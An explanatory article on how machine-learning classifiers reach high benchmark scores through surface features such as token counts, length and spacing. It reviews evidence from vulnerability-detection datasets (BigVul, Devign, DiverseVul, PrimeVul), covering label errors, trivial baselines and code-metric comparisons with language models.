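# How classifiers reach high benchmark accuracy through surface features such as token counts, and how to detect it

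## What a benchmark score measures and how a surface feature can raise it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories. It might sort emails into spam or not spam, chest X-rays into pneumonia or healthy, or source code into vulnerable or safe. Most classifiers today come from machine learning. Developers give a learning algorithm many examples, each with a label stating the correct category, and the algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels. Researchers compare the resulting models on benchmarks, which are shared datasets with an agreed scoring method.

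A benchmark score measures how well a model reproduces the labels of one dataset, not how it does so. If the vulnerable functions in a dataset happen to be longer than the safe ones, a model can classify most functions correctly by measuring length, and its score may look just like that of a model that finds the flaws. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), the paper that gave the problem its usual name, describes a medical example. A classifier detected pneumonia successfully on X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

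### Training, testing and the scoring measures

Developers usually split the labelled examples at random into a training set and a test set. The model learns only from the training set, so its test score shows whether it has learned something that applies to new examples or has just memorised the old ones.

In a two-category task one category counts as positive, here "vulnerable". A true positive (TP) is a vulnerable function that the model flags, and a false positive (FP) is a safe function that it flags. A false negative (FN) is a vulnerable function that it misses, and a true negative (TN) is a safe function that it leaves alone. The common measures follow from these four counts:

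- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of true cases found
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two, which is low whenever either of them is low

Unequal class sizes can make some of these metrics misleading. Suppose that 20 functions in 1,000 are vulnerable. A model that answers "safe" every time has an accuracy of 98%, but its recall and F1 are both zero. A model that answers "vulnerable" every time still gets a positive F1. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the share *p* of vulnerable functions, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which is 0.67 when the classes are equal and 0.04 when 2% of functions are vulnerable. An F1 of 0.67 is therefore no better than answering "vulnerable" every time on a balanced benchmark, but much better than doing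 so on a benchmark where 2% of functions are vulnerable.

Many classifiers output a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), as that threshold changes. The area under the curve, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. In an example from the documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, the negatives score 0.1 and 0.4 and the positives score 0.35 and 0.8. Three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with an average of 0.5 for random scores.

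AUROC does not depend on class proportions, which makes it easy to compare across datasets. But it is also easy to overinterpret, because precision does depend on them. A threshold that catches 90% of vulnerable functions and flags 10% of safe ones has a precision of 90% when the classes are the same size. If only 20 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable, the same threshold produces 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, a precision of about 16%.

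### Why a random split keeps accidental correlations

A random split draws the training and test sets from the same source, so their examples are treated as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Scoring a classifier on the test set is a sound check against memorising, but the split leaves any accidental pattern from data collection about equally common in both sets. If 80% of the long functions in the whole dataset are vulnerable, then so are about 80% of those in the test set, and a rule that exploits the pattern works there too.

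Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures drawn from the same distribution (an i.i.d. test). At least three rules would have worked on these pictures: the shape of the object, its position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. An i.i.d. test cannot show which rule the network uses, because they all give the same answers. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned position.

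### Spurious features, shortcuts and trivial baselines

A surface feature is a property of an input that a program can compute without understanding the input, such as its length, word counts or layout. A spurious feature is one that goes with the label in a dataset but is not what the task asks the classifier to recognise, like the metal token on the X-ray. Statisticians use "spurious" more strictly, for any correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that such a correlation can still be useful. For example, the brightness of the night and the range of the tide both follow the phase of the moon, so a model could predict one from the other fairly well. They surveyed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that rely on the causal definition. Instead, researchers object to a correlation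 because it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human would not use it, or using it does harm. The definition above is a version of the first objection, and people can disagree about how to apply it. For some tasks on code, it is an open question whether size is a spurious feature.

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature, so it works on the benchmark but fails where that feature no longer correlates with the label. A dataset can contain a spurious feature without a model trained on it using that feature as a shortcut. MNLI is a benchmark of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report that the word "never" is associated with contradiction in MNLI, with an odds ratio of 2.86. To test whether a trained model uses such a pattern,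 they had a language model edit the pattern out while keeping the relation between the sentences, then measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label dropped. The language model BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns they tested, and its close relative RoBERTa relied on six. On a sentiment task, the same procedure found correlated features but no reliance on any of them.

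A trivial baseline is a deliberately simple classifier whose score shows how much of a benchmark a program can solve without the skill under test. The simplest always gives the most common answer; scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring* recommends such "dummy" models for putting a score in context. Another baseline chooses its answer by length alone. Geirhos and colleagues mention a model that answers questions about a film without access to the film. If a trivial baseline does well, a larger model's good score is weak evidence that it has the skill.

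### Bag of words and TF-IDF

Between a length rule and a large neural network stands the bag of words, a representation that records how often each token occurs and discards the order. A token is a unit into which software cuts text or code before a model reads it: a word, a symbol or part of a word. Take two lines of code, ignoring punctuation:

1. `check(buf); copy(buf);`
2. `copy(buf); free(buf);`

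Each line becomes a row of counts, with one column for each token in the collection. A third line that copies the buffer before checking it, `copy(buf); check(buf);`, would have the same counts as line 1, although the order may determine whether the code is secure.

TF-IDF multiplies each of these counts (the term frequency) by a factor that is larger for tokens found in fewer documents (the inverse document frequency). In scikit-learn's default version, described in *Feature extraction*, the factor for a token *t* is ln((1 + *n*) / (1 + df(*t*))) + 1, where *n* is the number of documents and df(*t*) is the number that contain *t*. Here *n* is 2. The tokens `copy` and `buf` occur in both lines and get a factor of 1, while `check` and `free` occur in one line each and get ln(3/2) + 1, about 1.41. Dividing each row by its Euclidean length gives the final weights.

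| | check | copy | free | buf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1, counts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Line 2, counts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Line 1, TF-IDF | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Line 2, TF-IDF | 0 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.76 |

Raw token counts reveal an input's length, since each row sums to the number of tokens in the input. The final normalization in TF-IDF removes that total, but a long input still tends to have more non-zero columns than a short one.

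### Why learners settle on easy features

Neural networks rely on some useful features more than others. Geirhos and colleagues give several reasons, including that the usual training objective does little to drive further learning once a network has found a simple predictor, and that the usual optimisation method favours simple functions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues that shows how strong the effect can be. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, a 0 always with a car and a 1 always with a truck. Either half was enough to label every image correctly. The trained networks used only the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers.

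Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a formula for when this happens. They model the learner as choosing the rule *p* that minimises

L(*p*) + *N* × D(*p*)

where L(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, *N* the number of training examples, and D(*p*) the extra bits per example that the rule costs compared with the best possible prediction. To put invented numbers in: a length rule might take 100 bits to describe and waste 0.5 bits per example, and a proper analysis of the code might take 10,000 bits and waste 0.1. The length rule is then cheaper up to 24,750 examples. In experiments on images of digits with added colours or watermarks, the dataset sizes at which the theory predicted a switch between features correlated at 0.976 with those at which trained networks switched. More data is no general cure, however.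 Where the unreliable feature was complicated but predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, larger training sets moved the networks towards it.

Text length is among the easiest features for a classifier to use. In *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2023) describe meeting this problem in insurance work, where files on catastrophic claims and ordinary ones differ in length. They reproduced it with public Yelp reviews by removing negative reviews shorter than 127 tokens and positive reviews longer than that from the training set. They then trained RoBERTa, a transformer (the network design behind modern language models), on the rest. It scored 100% on test reviews with the same skew and 0% on reviews with the skew reversed. The reversed set still expressed opinions plainly, and the same model scored 97.1% on it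 when trained on the unaltered data.

They then varied how far the lengths of the two classes overlapped in training:

| Overlap in training | Whole test set | Same skew | Reversed skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% (unaltered) | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| 80% | 94% | 99% | 89% |
| 50% | 75% | 99% | 43% |
| 25% | 64% | 100% | 19% |
| 0% | 56% | 100% | 0% |

The "same skew" column shows the accuracy that a random split of the skewed data would give, and it rises as the model gets worse. Each figure comes from a single run, but Amazon reviews gave nearly the same pattern, and so did three other transformers, including a larger RoBERTa. On MNLI, which has three classes, accuracy under the reversed skew was 13.3%, well below chance. The skews are artificial, and most are more severe than a real dataset is likely to have. They were also easy to undo. When Baillargeon and Lamontagne removed the training reviews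 whose lengths occurred in only one class, accuracy on the whole test set at 25% overlap rose from 64.5% to 97.5%.

### A worked example

A hypothetical benchmark contains 1,000 functions, half of them vulnerable. The trivial baseline labels a function vulnerable if it is long. The model is a neural network whose inner workings nobody has examined.

| Group | Functions | Rule right | Model right |
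|---|---|---|---|
| Short, safe | 400 | 400 | 390 |
| Short, vulnerable | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Long, safe | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Long, vulnerable | 400 | 400 | 390 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 820 (82%) |

The rule has an accuracy of 80%. Because the table is symmetrical, its precision, recall and F1 are also 80%, and its AUROC is 0.80, so switching measures would not reveal that the rule relies on a surface feature. Without the rule's 80% for comparison, the model's 82% would look like the score of a working detector.

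Balancing the classes within each length group, for instance by drawing 100 functions at random from each row, removes the information that length carries about the label. The rule then gets 200 of the 400 functions right, or 50%. The model is right on 97.5% of the functions in the two large rows and 20% of those in the two small ones, so its expected score is 97.5 + 20 + 20 + 97.5 = 235 right, or 58.75%. That is still 8.75 points above chance, so the model has learned something besides length, but far less than one would infer from its original score of 82%.

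A different model might classify 82% of the functions in each row correctly. It would get 328 + 82 + 82 + 328 = 820 functions right on the original benchmark, which is the same score, and it would still score 82% after balancing.

The model gets only a fifth of the short vulnerable functions right because it calls most short functions safe. These functions may be hard to judge, but random guessing would get half of them right. The model also calls most long functions vulnerable. Balancing also changes what the score measures. The 82% is a fair forecast of how often the model will be right on code outside the benchmark, if long functions there are vulnerable as often as they are in the benchmark, but it is a poor measure of whether the model can recognise a vulnerability.

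### When surface features carry real information

A benchmark score can be meaningful even if a classifier can reach it by counting words. Puri, Kung and colleagues (2021) built *CodeNet*, a collection of almost 14 million programs that people had submitted to two programming-practice websites. In one of its benchmarks, a classifier must identify which of 1,400 problems a given C++ program solves. Their simplest classifier received only the relative frequencies of 56 operators and keywords, with no variable names, comments, numbers or token order. It chose the right problem 64.5% of the time, compared with 0.071% for random guessing.

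This is probably because a program's mix of loops, conditions and arithmetic depends on its algorithm, which in turn depends on the problem. The counts are surface features, but they are hard to call spurious, though some definitions would. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) discusses an argument by Gardner and colleagues that in language understanding every simple correlation between an input feature and a label is spurious. If the same rule applied to code, the operator counts would be spurious, as would the metal token on the X-ray. The *CodeNet* results also suggest what the counts miss. A network that read the same 56 kinds of token in their original order reached 93.7%, and the best model, which used the programs' syntax trees, reached 96.4%.

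## Word counts on three vulnerability datasets

*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2025) reports that a small classifier given only word counts came close to the best published results on two popular vulnerability datasets. There is less reason to expect counts to help here than in *CodeNet*, where operator counts understandably help identify the problem a program solves. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, such as a missing check that lets a program write past the end of a buffer. It usually depends on the order of operations and the values that reach them, which word counts don't record.

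Risse and colleagues first surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection, published from 2020 to 2024 in leading software-engineering and security venues. In 71 of them (88%), the task is function-level vulnerability detection, in which a classifier receives the text of a single function, a named block of code that other parts of a program can call, and must decide whether it contains a security flaw. BigVul and Devign are the most widely used datasets, with 36 papers using each. They studied both, along with DiverseVul, a newer and larger dataset.

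### How security fixes become labels

No tool can reliably determine whether a function is vulnerable, so the people who build these datasets use past fixes to label the code. Developers record each set of edits to a project as a commit, usually with a message explaining it. The dataset builders look for commits that fix security flaws and label the earlier version of each changed function vulnerable.

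In *Devign*, Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019) introduced a dataset and a detector of the same name. They searched the commit messages of open-source projects for security-related keywords, and three researchers then checked the matching commits by hand. The public data cover two projects, FFmpeg and QEMU. BigVul draws on fixes in 348 projects that are linked from CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. For *DiverseVul*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) gathered 7,514 commits from websites that track security issues.

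| | Devign | BigVul | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 27,318 | 188,636 | 349,437 |
| Labelled vulnerable | 46% | 6% | 5% |
| Source of the safe functions | Commits unrelated to security | Untouched functions in the files that a fix edited | Untouched functions in those files, and repaired versions |

All three datasets label every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable, on the assumption that it was part of the flaw. Suppose a developer repairs a buffer overflow by giving a function a new parameter for the buffer's size. Every function that calls it must now pass that size, so the same commit changes the callers, and they are all labeled vulnerable. Developers also tidy spacing and comments in these commits, and the functions they tidy get the same label.

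To measure the damage, two of the researchers each read 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 drawn at random from each dataset, together with the fix commits and any CVE reports. This took more than 150 hours. They confirmed 39 of the functions in BigVul, 47 in Devign and 65 in DiverseVul, or 151 in all, and could not decide on three. The rest had the wrong label, for these reasons:

| Reason for the wrong label | BigVul | Devign | DiverseVul |
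|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong commit identified as the fix | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| Function edited only to fit a change elsewhere | 29 | 19 | 23 |
| Unrelated edit, such as spacing or comments | 19 | 4 | 11 |

Other audits agree that the labels are poor, but their estimates differ. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, accepted 54% of the vulnerable labels they checked in BigVul and 80% in Devign. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, accepted only 24% in Devign. Risse and colleagues suggest two partial explanations for the higher figures from Croft and colleagues. The more convincing one is that the standards differed. Croft and colleagues accepted a label if the changed lines were relevant to the reported vulnerability, and they counted ambiguous cases as correct. The other is that their figures also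 cover safe functions, but Croft and colleagues write that they checked only functions labelled vulnerable. The samples are also small. With 100 functions, an estimate of 39% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

Safe labels can be wrong too, since a function that one fix leaves alone may contain a flaw that nobody has found yet.

### Flaws that depend on the caller

The two researchers judged whether a reader could recognise the vulnerability in each of the 151 confirmed functions from its own code alone. They agreed on 98% of these judgements, settled the others by discussion, and concluded that a reader could not do so for any of the functions. The vulnerability depended on the behaviour of another function that the code calls in 73 cases, on the arguments the function receives in 64, and on type definitions, global settings or the machine running the program in the other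 14.

One of the functions in DiverseVul comes from TensorFlow Lite, a library for running machine-learning models on small devices. Reduced to its essentials, it looks like this:

```c
int slice_size(int input_size, int num_splits) {
    if (input_size % num_splits != 0)
        return ERROR;               /* uneven split */
    return input_size / num_splits;
}
```

The `%` operator divides the first number by the second and returns the remainder, so the program crashes if `num_splits` is zero. Whether that can happen depends on code elsewhere. Here are two hypothetical callers:

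```c
/* Caller A */
if (n > 0) slice_size(size, n);

/* Caller B */
slice_size(size, read_number(file));
```

If A is the only caller, the crash never occurs. If B is the caller, anyone who can supply the file can crash the program. The text of `slice_size` is the same in both programs, so a classifier that receives only this text must give the same answer for both and will be wrong about one of them.

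Risse and colleagues also took 90 functions labelled safe, 30 from each dataset, and tried to invent surrounding code that would make each one vulnerable. They succeeded for 82. One of these functions copies fields from one record to another and crashes if the caller passes a null pointer as the source. C functions can fail this test fairly easily, since C programmers often leave null checks to the caller.

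They conclude that asking for a yes-or-no answer about isolated functions is not a sound way to evaluate vulnerability detection. Their evidence is good, but one of their rules favored this conclusion. When developers could have fixed a flaw in either a function or its caller, the researchers counted the function as the vulnerable one, and such a flaw depends on the caller almost by definition. They also found no self-contained vulnerabilities among 151 cases, but the true share in such data could still be as high as about 2%.

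A classifier can beat chance without relying on surface features. A function that copies data from a network packet without checking its length is more likely to be vulnerable than one that adds two constants, regardless of what code calls them. A classifier could learn such differences in risk and make useful predictions, even if it couldn't determine whether any particular function is vulnerable. Missing context limits how accurate such a classifier can be, but nobody has measured that limit.

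### The word-count experiment

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp and colleagues (2022) had already used a simple classifier to cast doubt on a vulnerability detector. The detector, VulDeePecker, is a neural network that reads short code snippets token by token. They used 39,757 snippets, 26% of them labelled vulnerable. For comparison, they trained a linear support vector machine, which gives each feature a weight and adds the weights up, using runs of three consecutive tokens as features.

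| | Parameters | AUROC | Recall at 2.9% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 1,200,000 | 0.984 | 81.8% |
| Linear model | 66,000 | 0.986 | 96.3% |

VulDeePecker and the linear model have nearly the same AUROC, but at a realistic threshold the linear model misses far fewer vulnerable snippets. Arp and colleagues also found that brackets, commas and the placeholders that VulDeePecker substitutes for numbers were among the tokens that most influenced its output. They concluded that the network was combining accidental features of the dataset instead of following the logic of the code.

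Runs of three tokens still preserve a little word order. Risse and colleagues removed even that, and gave the counts to a gradient boosting classifier, which is a sum of many small decision trees. Each tree asks a few questions about the counts, such as whether `len` occurs more than three times, and outputs a number that depends on the answers. In its standard form, training goes as follows:

1. Give every function the same starting probability, the share of vulnerable functions in the training data. On BigVul this is about 0.045.
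2. Compute each function's error, which is its label (1 or 0) minus its current probability. At first this is 0.955 for a vulnerable function and −0.045 for a safe one.
3. Fit a small tree that predicts these errors from the word counts.
4. Add a fraction of the tree's output to each function's score, convert the scores back to probabilities, and return to step 2.

The score after *m* trees is F*ₘ*(*x*) = F*ₘ*₋₁(*x*) + ν*hₘ*(*x*), where *hₘ* is the new tree and ν the fraction, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−F)). Each tree is fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The classifier can therefore pick up combinations, such as many uses of `len` together with few of `static`. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

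The table compares it with the best published models that Risse and colleagues found. The last column shows what a program would score by calling every function vulnerable. It is based on the shares of vulnerable functions that Risse and colleagues report, which are 4.5% in BigVul, 47.9% in Devign and 5.4% in DiverseVul.

| | Word counts | Best published model | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
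| BigVul, F1 | 0.86 | 0.96 (DeepDFA) | 0.09 |
| Devign, F1 | 0.62 | 0.68 (SNOPY) | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul, F1 | 0.11 | 0.48 (CodeT5 Small) | 0.10 |
| Devign, accuracy | 0.63 | 0.68 (PDBERT) | 0.48 |

**BigVul.** The comparison holds fully. Labeling every example as vulnerable gives a very low F1, so an F1 of 0.86 from word counts means that they carry a lot of information about the labels.

**Devign.** The F1 comparison is nearly useless, because flagging every function as vulnerable scores higher than the word-count model and within 0.03 of the best published score. (Croft and colleagues put the vulnerable share at 45.6%, which would lower the flag-everything score to 0.63, still just ahead of word counts.) Accuracy is more informative. Calling every function safe would be right 52.1% of the time, against 63.2% for word counts and 67.6% for PDBERT, the best model. Word counts therefore achieve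 11.1 of the 15.5 points that PDBERT gains over that baseline, which suggests that PDBERT has not learned much more than the word-count model. The word-count model has still learned something about the labels, despite its low F1. Its accuracy and F1 together imply that it flags about half of the functions, that about 61% of its alarms are correct and that it catches about 63% of the vulnerable functions.

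**DiverseVul.** Word counts score barely higher than flagging every function. Risse and colleagues say this may mean the dataset has fewer exploitable features, but that it does not prove it. They are right to be cautious, because F1 depends on the threshold for flagging a function. A classifier that is correct in 60% of its flags but catches only 6% of vulnerable functions also has an F1 of 0.11. An AUROC would show whether the counts rank vulnerable functions above safe ones.

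The 0.48 on DiverseVul may not be directly comparable either. Chen and colleagues ran their main experiments on an older dataset, on a pool of older datasets including BigVul and Devign, and on that pool with DiverseVul added. Their best scores, 47% to 49%, came from the last setup. F1 fell from 49% to 9.4% when they tested on projects absent from the training data.

### Duplicates and leaks in BigVul

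Word counts score 0.86 on BigVul and 0.11 on DiverseVul, although the two datasets have similar labelling rules and similar shares of vulnerable functions. Labelling from fix commits is therefore unlikely to fully explain the high score on BigVul, and something more specific to that dataset probably contributes.

Duplicate functions explain little of the word-count model's score on BigVul. A model can memorize the label of a function that appears in both the training and test sets. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul's public split were exact copies of training functions, compared with 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in Devign. Even if the word-count model got every copy right purely from memory, removing the copies would lower its F1 only from 0.86 to about 0.84.

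Near-copies are more common. Croft and colleagues tested their effect on LineVul, a detector built on CodeBERT, which is a neural network pre-trained on source code. They scored LineVul by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random ones. When they removed the duplicates that the training and test sets shared, the score fell from 0.830 to 0.829 on BigVul and from 0.284 to 0.244 on Devign. Duplicates therefore do not explain LineVul's success on BigVul, but a word-count model, which they did not test, might depend more on near-copies.

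Spacing looks much more suspicious. *Multitask-based Evaluation of Open-Source LLM on Software Vulnerability* (2024) examines why LineVul scored far lower in a new evaluation than in its original one. It lists three clean-up steps, none of which changes what the code does, and gives the F1 after retraining on each version of BigVul. UniXcoder is another network pre-trained on code.

| Version of BigVul | LineVul | UniXcoder |
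|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Blank lines removed | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Comments removed | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Spaces at the start and end of lines removed | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The paper's explanation is that these networks attend to every token, including meaningless ones. They do, but meaningless tokens can raise a test score only if they correlate with the labels. Indentation makes code easier to follow, so losing it could account for some of the drop, but a loss of more than half the F1 seems too large to attribute to readability. More likely, vulnerable and safe functions in this version of BigVul are spaced differently, perhaps because different programs extracted or formatted them. Training a classifier on only the spaces would test this.

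*Dataflow Analysis-Inspired Deep Learning for Efficient Vulnerability Detection* (2022), which introduced DeepDFA, reports scores consistent with this. On BigVul, LineVul had an F1 of 91.6%, while plain CodeBERT, the model it is built on, had 22.7%. Three graph-based networks scored between 24% and 34%. These low scores are close to what LineVul and UniXcoder achieved without the spaces. A difference in how researchers prepared the inputs could explain the gap, though the scores alone are not enough to confirm it.

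Spacing probably does not explain the word-count result, however, because ordinary word counters discard spaces. Function headers could leak the label through words. A C function normally begins with the type of value it returns, such as `int`. In *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*, Nepal, Aryal and colleagues (2026) found that BigVul's preprocessing had deleted the return type from some of the vulnerable functions. One of the BigVul functions that Risse and colleagues print has this defect. If safe functions kept their return types more often, a missing `int` would be a clue to the label. Nepal and colleagues studied only vulnerable functions, so their results don't show whether safe functions did. Comments also contain words, but removing them barely reduced the neural networks' performance. The cause of the word-count score of 0.86 has not been established.

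LineVul performs poorly on other datasets after training on BigVul. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) reports an F1 of 91% on BigVul but 1.9% on Devign, which means the model caught only about 1% of Devign's vulnerable functions. Its F1 was 13% on ICVul, another collection of real code, and zero on Juliet, a set of artificial test programs. The datasets differ in many other ways, including their labels and class proportions, so leaks may not be the only cause.

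### Equal scores and equal mechanisms

Risse and colleagues showed that a classifier can reach scores like those of the published models without understanding the code. They acknowledge that the main limit of their experiment is that it does not prove the published models get their scores from spurious features. Two classifiers can reach the same F1 by getting different functions right, or by getting the same functions right for different reasons. Later in the paper, they nevertheless call spurious correlations "the only plausible explanation" for the models' good performance, which is a stronger claim than the word counts support.

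The label errors are a better argument, at least for BigVul. A perfect detector would flag every function containing a real vulnerability and no others. If only a share *a* of the functions labelled vulnerable are vulnerable, its recall against the labels would be *a*. Its precision would be at most 1, and lower if some functions labelled safe are vulnerable, so its F1 would be at most 2*a*/(1 + *a*).

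| | Share of vulnerable labels confirmed | Highest F1 for a perfect detector | Best published F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 39% | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 65% | 0.79 | 0.48 |

On BigVul, the published score is far above what a perfect detector could achieve. Even with the more generous 54% from Croft and colleagues, the limit would be 0.70. The best models must therefore be reproducing many wrong labels, which they cannot do by recognising vulnerabilities. This argument does not work for DiverseVul, and for Devign it depends on which audit is right, since the 80% that Croft and colleagues accepted would allow a score of 0.89.

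This does not show which features the models use. In *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction*, Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski (2025) estimated how much each line of code contributed to LineVul's decisions on BigVul. In the vulnerable functions that LineVul classified correctly, only 62% of the lines changed by the security fixes contributed to the decision. At least one comment contributed in 39% of these functions.

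They then deleted all comments, added repaired functions as safe examples, and dropped every vulnerable function whose code was now identical to its repaired version. The number of vulnerable functions fell from 10,900 to 7,716, but LineVul's F1 rose from 92% to 96%. Comments evidently influenced the model but were not the source of its high score. A contribution estimate of this kind also depends on the method used to compute it. Changing a feature and checking whether the predictions change is a more direct test. *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (2023) did this by replacing variable names with ones typical of the opposite class, which lowered F1 by up to 11.5% on Devign and 20% on BigVul.

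## Code metrics against language models on PrimeVul

BigVul and Devign contain so many wrong labels that a good score from word counts may reflect flaws in the data. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on PrimeVul, a dataset that Ding and colleagues built to avoid such flaws. Weissberg's team gave a conventional classifier 23 numbers per function, such as its number of loops and local variables. The classifier reached an F1 of 20.32%, against 20.69% for UniXcoder, the best of the language models they trained. They then tested whether the language models use the same kind of information as the classifier, which the word-count experiment had left open.

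### PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues merged the security fixes in BigVul, DiverseVul and two similar collections, CrossVul and CVEfixes. They left out Devign because many of its commits are unrelated to security.

Instead of labelling every function that a fix touches as vulnerable, PrimeVul accepts a function only if it meets one of these conditions:

- It is the only function that the commit changed.
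- The US National Vulnerability Database names it in the description of the flaw, or names its file, and the commit changed no other function in that file.

The researchers checked samples of 50 functions and confirmed 86% of the labels from the single-function rule and 92% of those from the database rule. The audits of BigVul all confirmed a far smaller share of its labels.

PrimeVul removes duplicates by stripping all spaces and line breaks from each function and keeping only one copy of any text that occurs more than once. This also removes functions that a fix merely reformatted. PrimeVul then splits the data by date, using the oldest 80% of commits for training, the next 10% for choosing between versions of a model, and the newest 10% for testing. Functions from one commit always go in the same set. In a random split, a model can train on one function from a commit and be tested on another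 with the same flaw and repair.

The original dataset has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions from 755 projects. The safe functions include the repaired versions of vulnerable ones. A later release keeps only the vulnerabilities for which the maintainers found further details, according to the project's code page, DLVulDet's *PrimeVul* (2024). Weissberg and colleagues probably used this release, since they count 224,533 functions, 6,062 of them vulnerable. In its test set, 549 (2.2%) of the 24,788 functions are vulnerable, according to *PrimeVul Embeddings for PU Learning*, a page that redistributes the data.

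Scores are much lower on PrimeVul than on BigVul. After training on BigVul, StarCoder 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 68% on BigVul but 3% on PrimeVul. Training it on PrimeVul raised the PrimeVul score only to 18%. *AEGIS* (2026) calls PrimeVul the most rigorous benchmark for function-level detection.

PrimeVul's better labels, fewer duplicates and split by date don't control for function length, and its longer functions are more often vulnerable. Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating fix reversal* that ranking functions by length alone gives about the same AUROC as a trained CodeBERT.

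### The 23 metrics

Software engineers have used code metrics since the 1970s to estimate how complex a program is. Weissberg and colleagues chose metrics computable from the syntax tree of a single function. A syntax tree divides code into nested parts. A function contains statements, an `if` statement contains a condition and a body, and so on down to single names and numbers.

| Group | What the metrics measure |
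|---|---|
| Code smells (5) | Unexplained numbers ("magic numbers"), `goto` statements, function pointers, calls whose result goes unused, `if` statements without `else` |
| Complexity (12) | Cyclomatic complexity (roughly, the number of branching decisions), loops, nested loops, deepest loop nesting, parameters, nested control structures, their deepest nesting, the most control structures inside one other, return statements, type casts, local variables, the most operands in one expression |
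| Memory (3) | Memory allocations, pointer dereferences, pointer arithmetic |
| Syntax tree (3) | Number of nodes, height, average number of children per node |

Every metric has the same form, which comes from functional programming and goes by the name filter-map-reduce:

μ(*t*) = R(M(F(*t*)))

Here *t* is the syntax tree. The filter F returns every part of the tree that matches a pattern, the map M turns each into a number, and the reduction R combines the numbers, usually by adding them but sometimes by taking their maximum or average.

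Take this invented function, which reads a size from two bytes of a buffer:

```c
int get_size(unsigned char *buf, int len) {
    int size = 0;
    size = buf[4] * 256 + buf[5];
    if (len < 6 || len > 4096)
        return -1;
    return size;
}
```

The number of magic numbers in it works out as follows:

1. Filter: return every number written in the code. These are 0, 4, 256, 5, 6, 4096 and −1.
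2. Map: give each number a 1, except for −1, 0 and 1, which get a 0 because programmers use them constantly. The result is 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.
3. Reduce: add these up, which gives 5.

To count local variables, the filter returns the declarations, the map assigns 1 to each, and the sum is 1. A line such as `int size, kind;` would also count once because it is a single declaration.

The function reads bytes 4 and 5 before checking that the buffer is long enough to contain them. Moving the assignment below the `if` statement would fix this flaw without changing any of the 23 metrics, so the metrics cannot reveal it.

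### Scores on PrimeVul

Weissberg and colleagues gave the 23 code metrics to a program that automatically searches fifteen kinds of conventional classifier, including decision forests and small neural networks, and combines the best. They limited it to ten minutes on four processor cores. The combined classifier has about 7 million parameters, which is a lot for 23 inputs but about 6% of UniXcoder's 125 million.

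They compared it with five language models that they fine-tuned on PrimeVul, and repeated each experiment ten times. They also prompted two general-purpose models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, to reason step by step about 2,000 of the test functions. The table gives all scores in percent, with 90% confidence intervals for F1. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Random scores give an AUPRC about equal to the share of functions that are vulnerable. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of safe functions that the classifier labels as safe, so random guessing gives 50% on average.

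| | Parameters | F1 | AUPRC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code metrics | 7 million | 20.32 ± 0.59 | 13.80 | 62.2 |
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 20.69 ± 1.43 | 13.32 | 67.2 |
| PDBERT | 125 million | 19.50 ± 1.17 | 13.38 | 69.2 |
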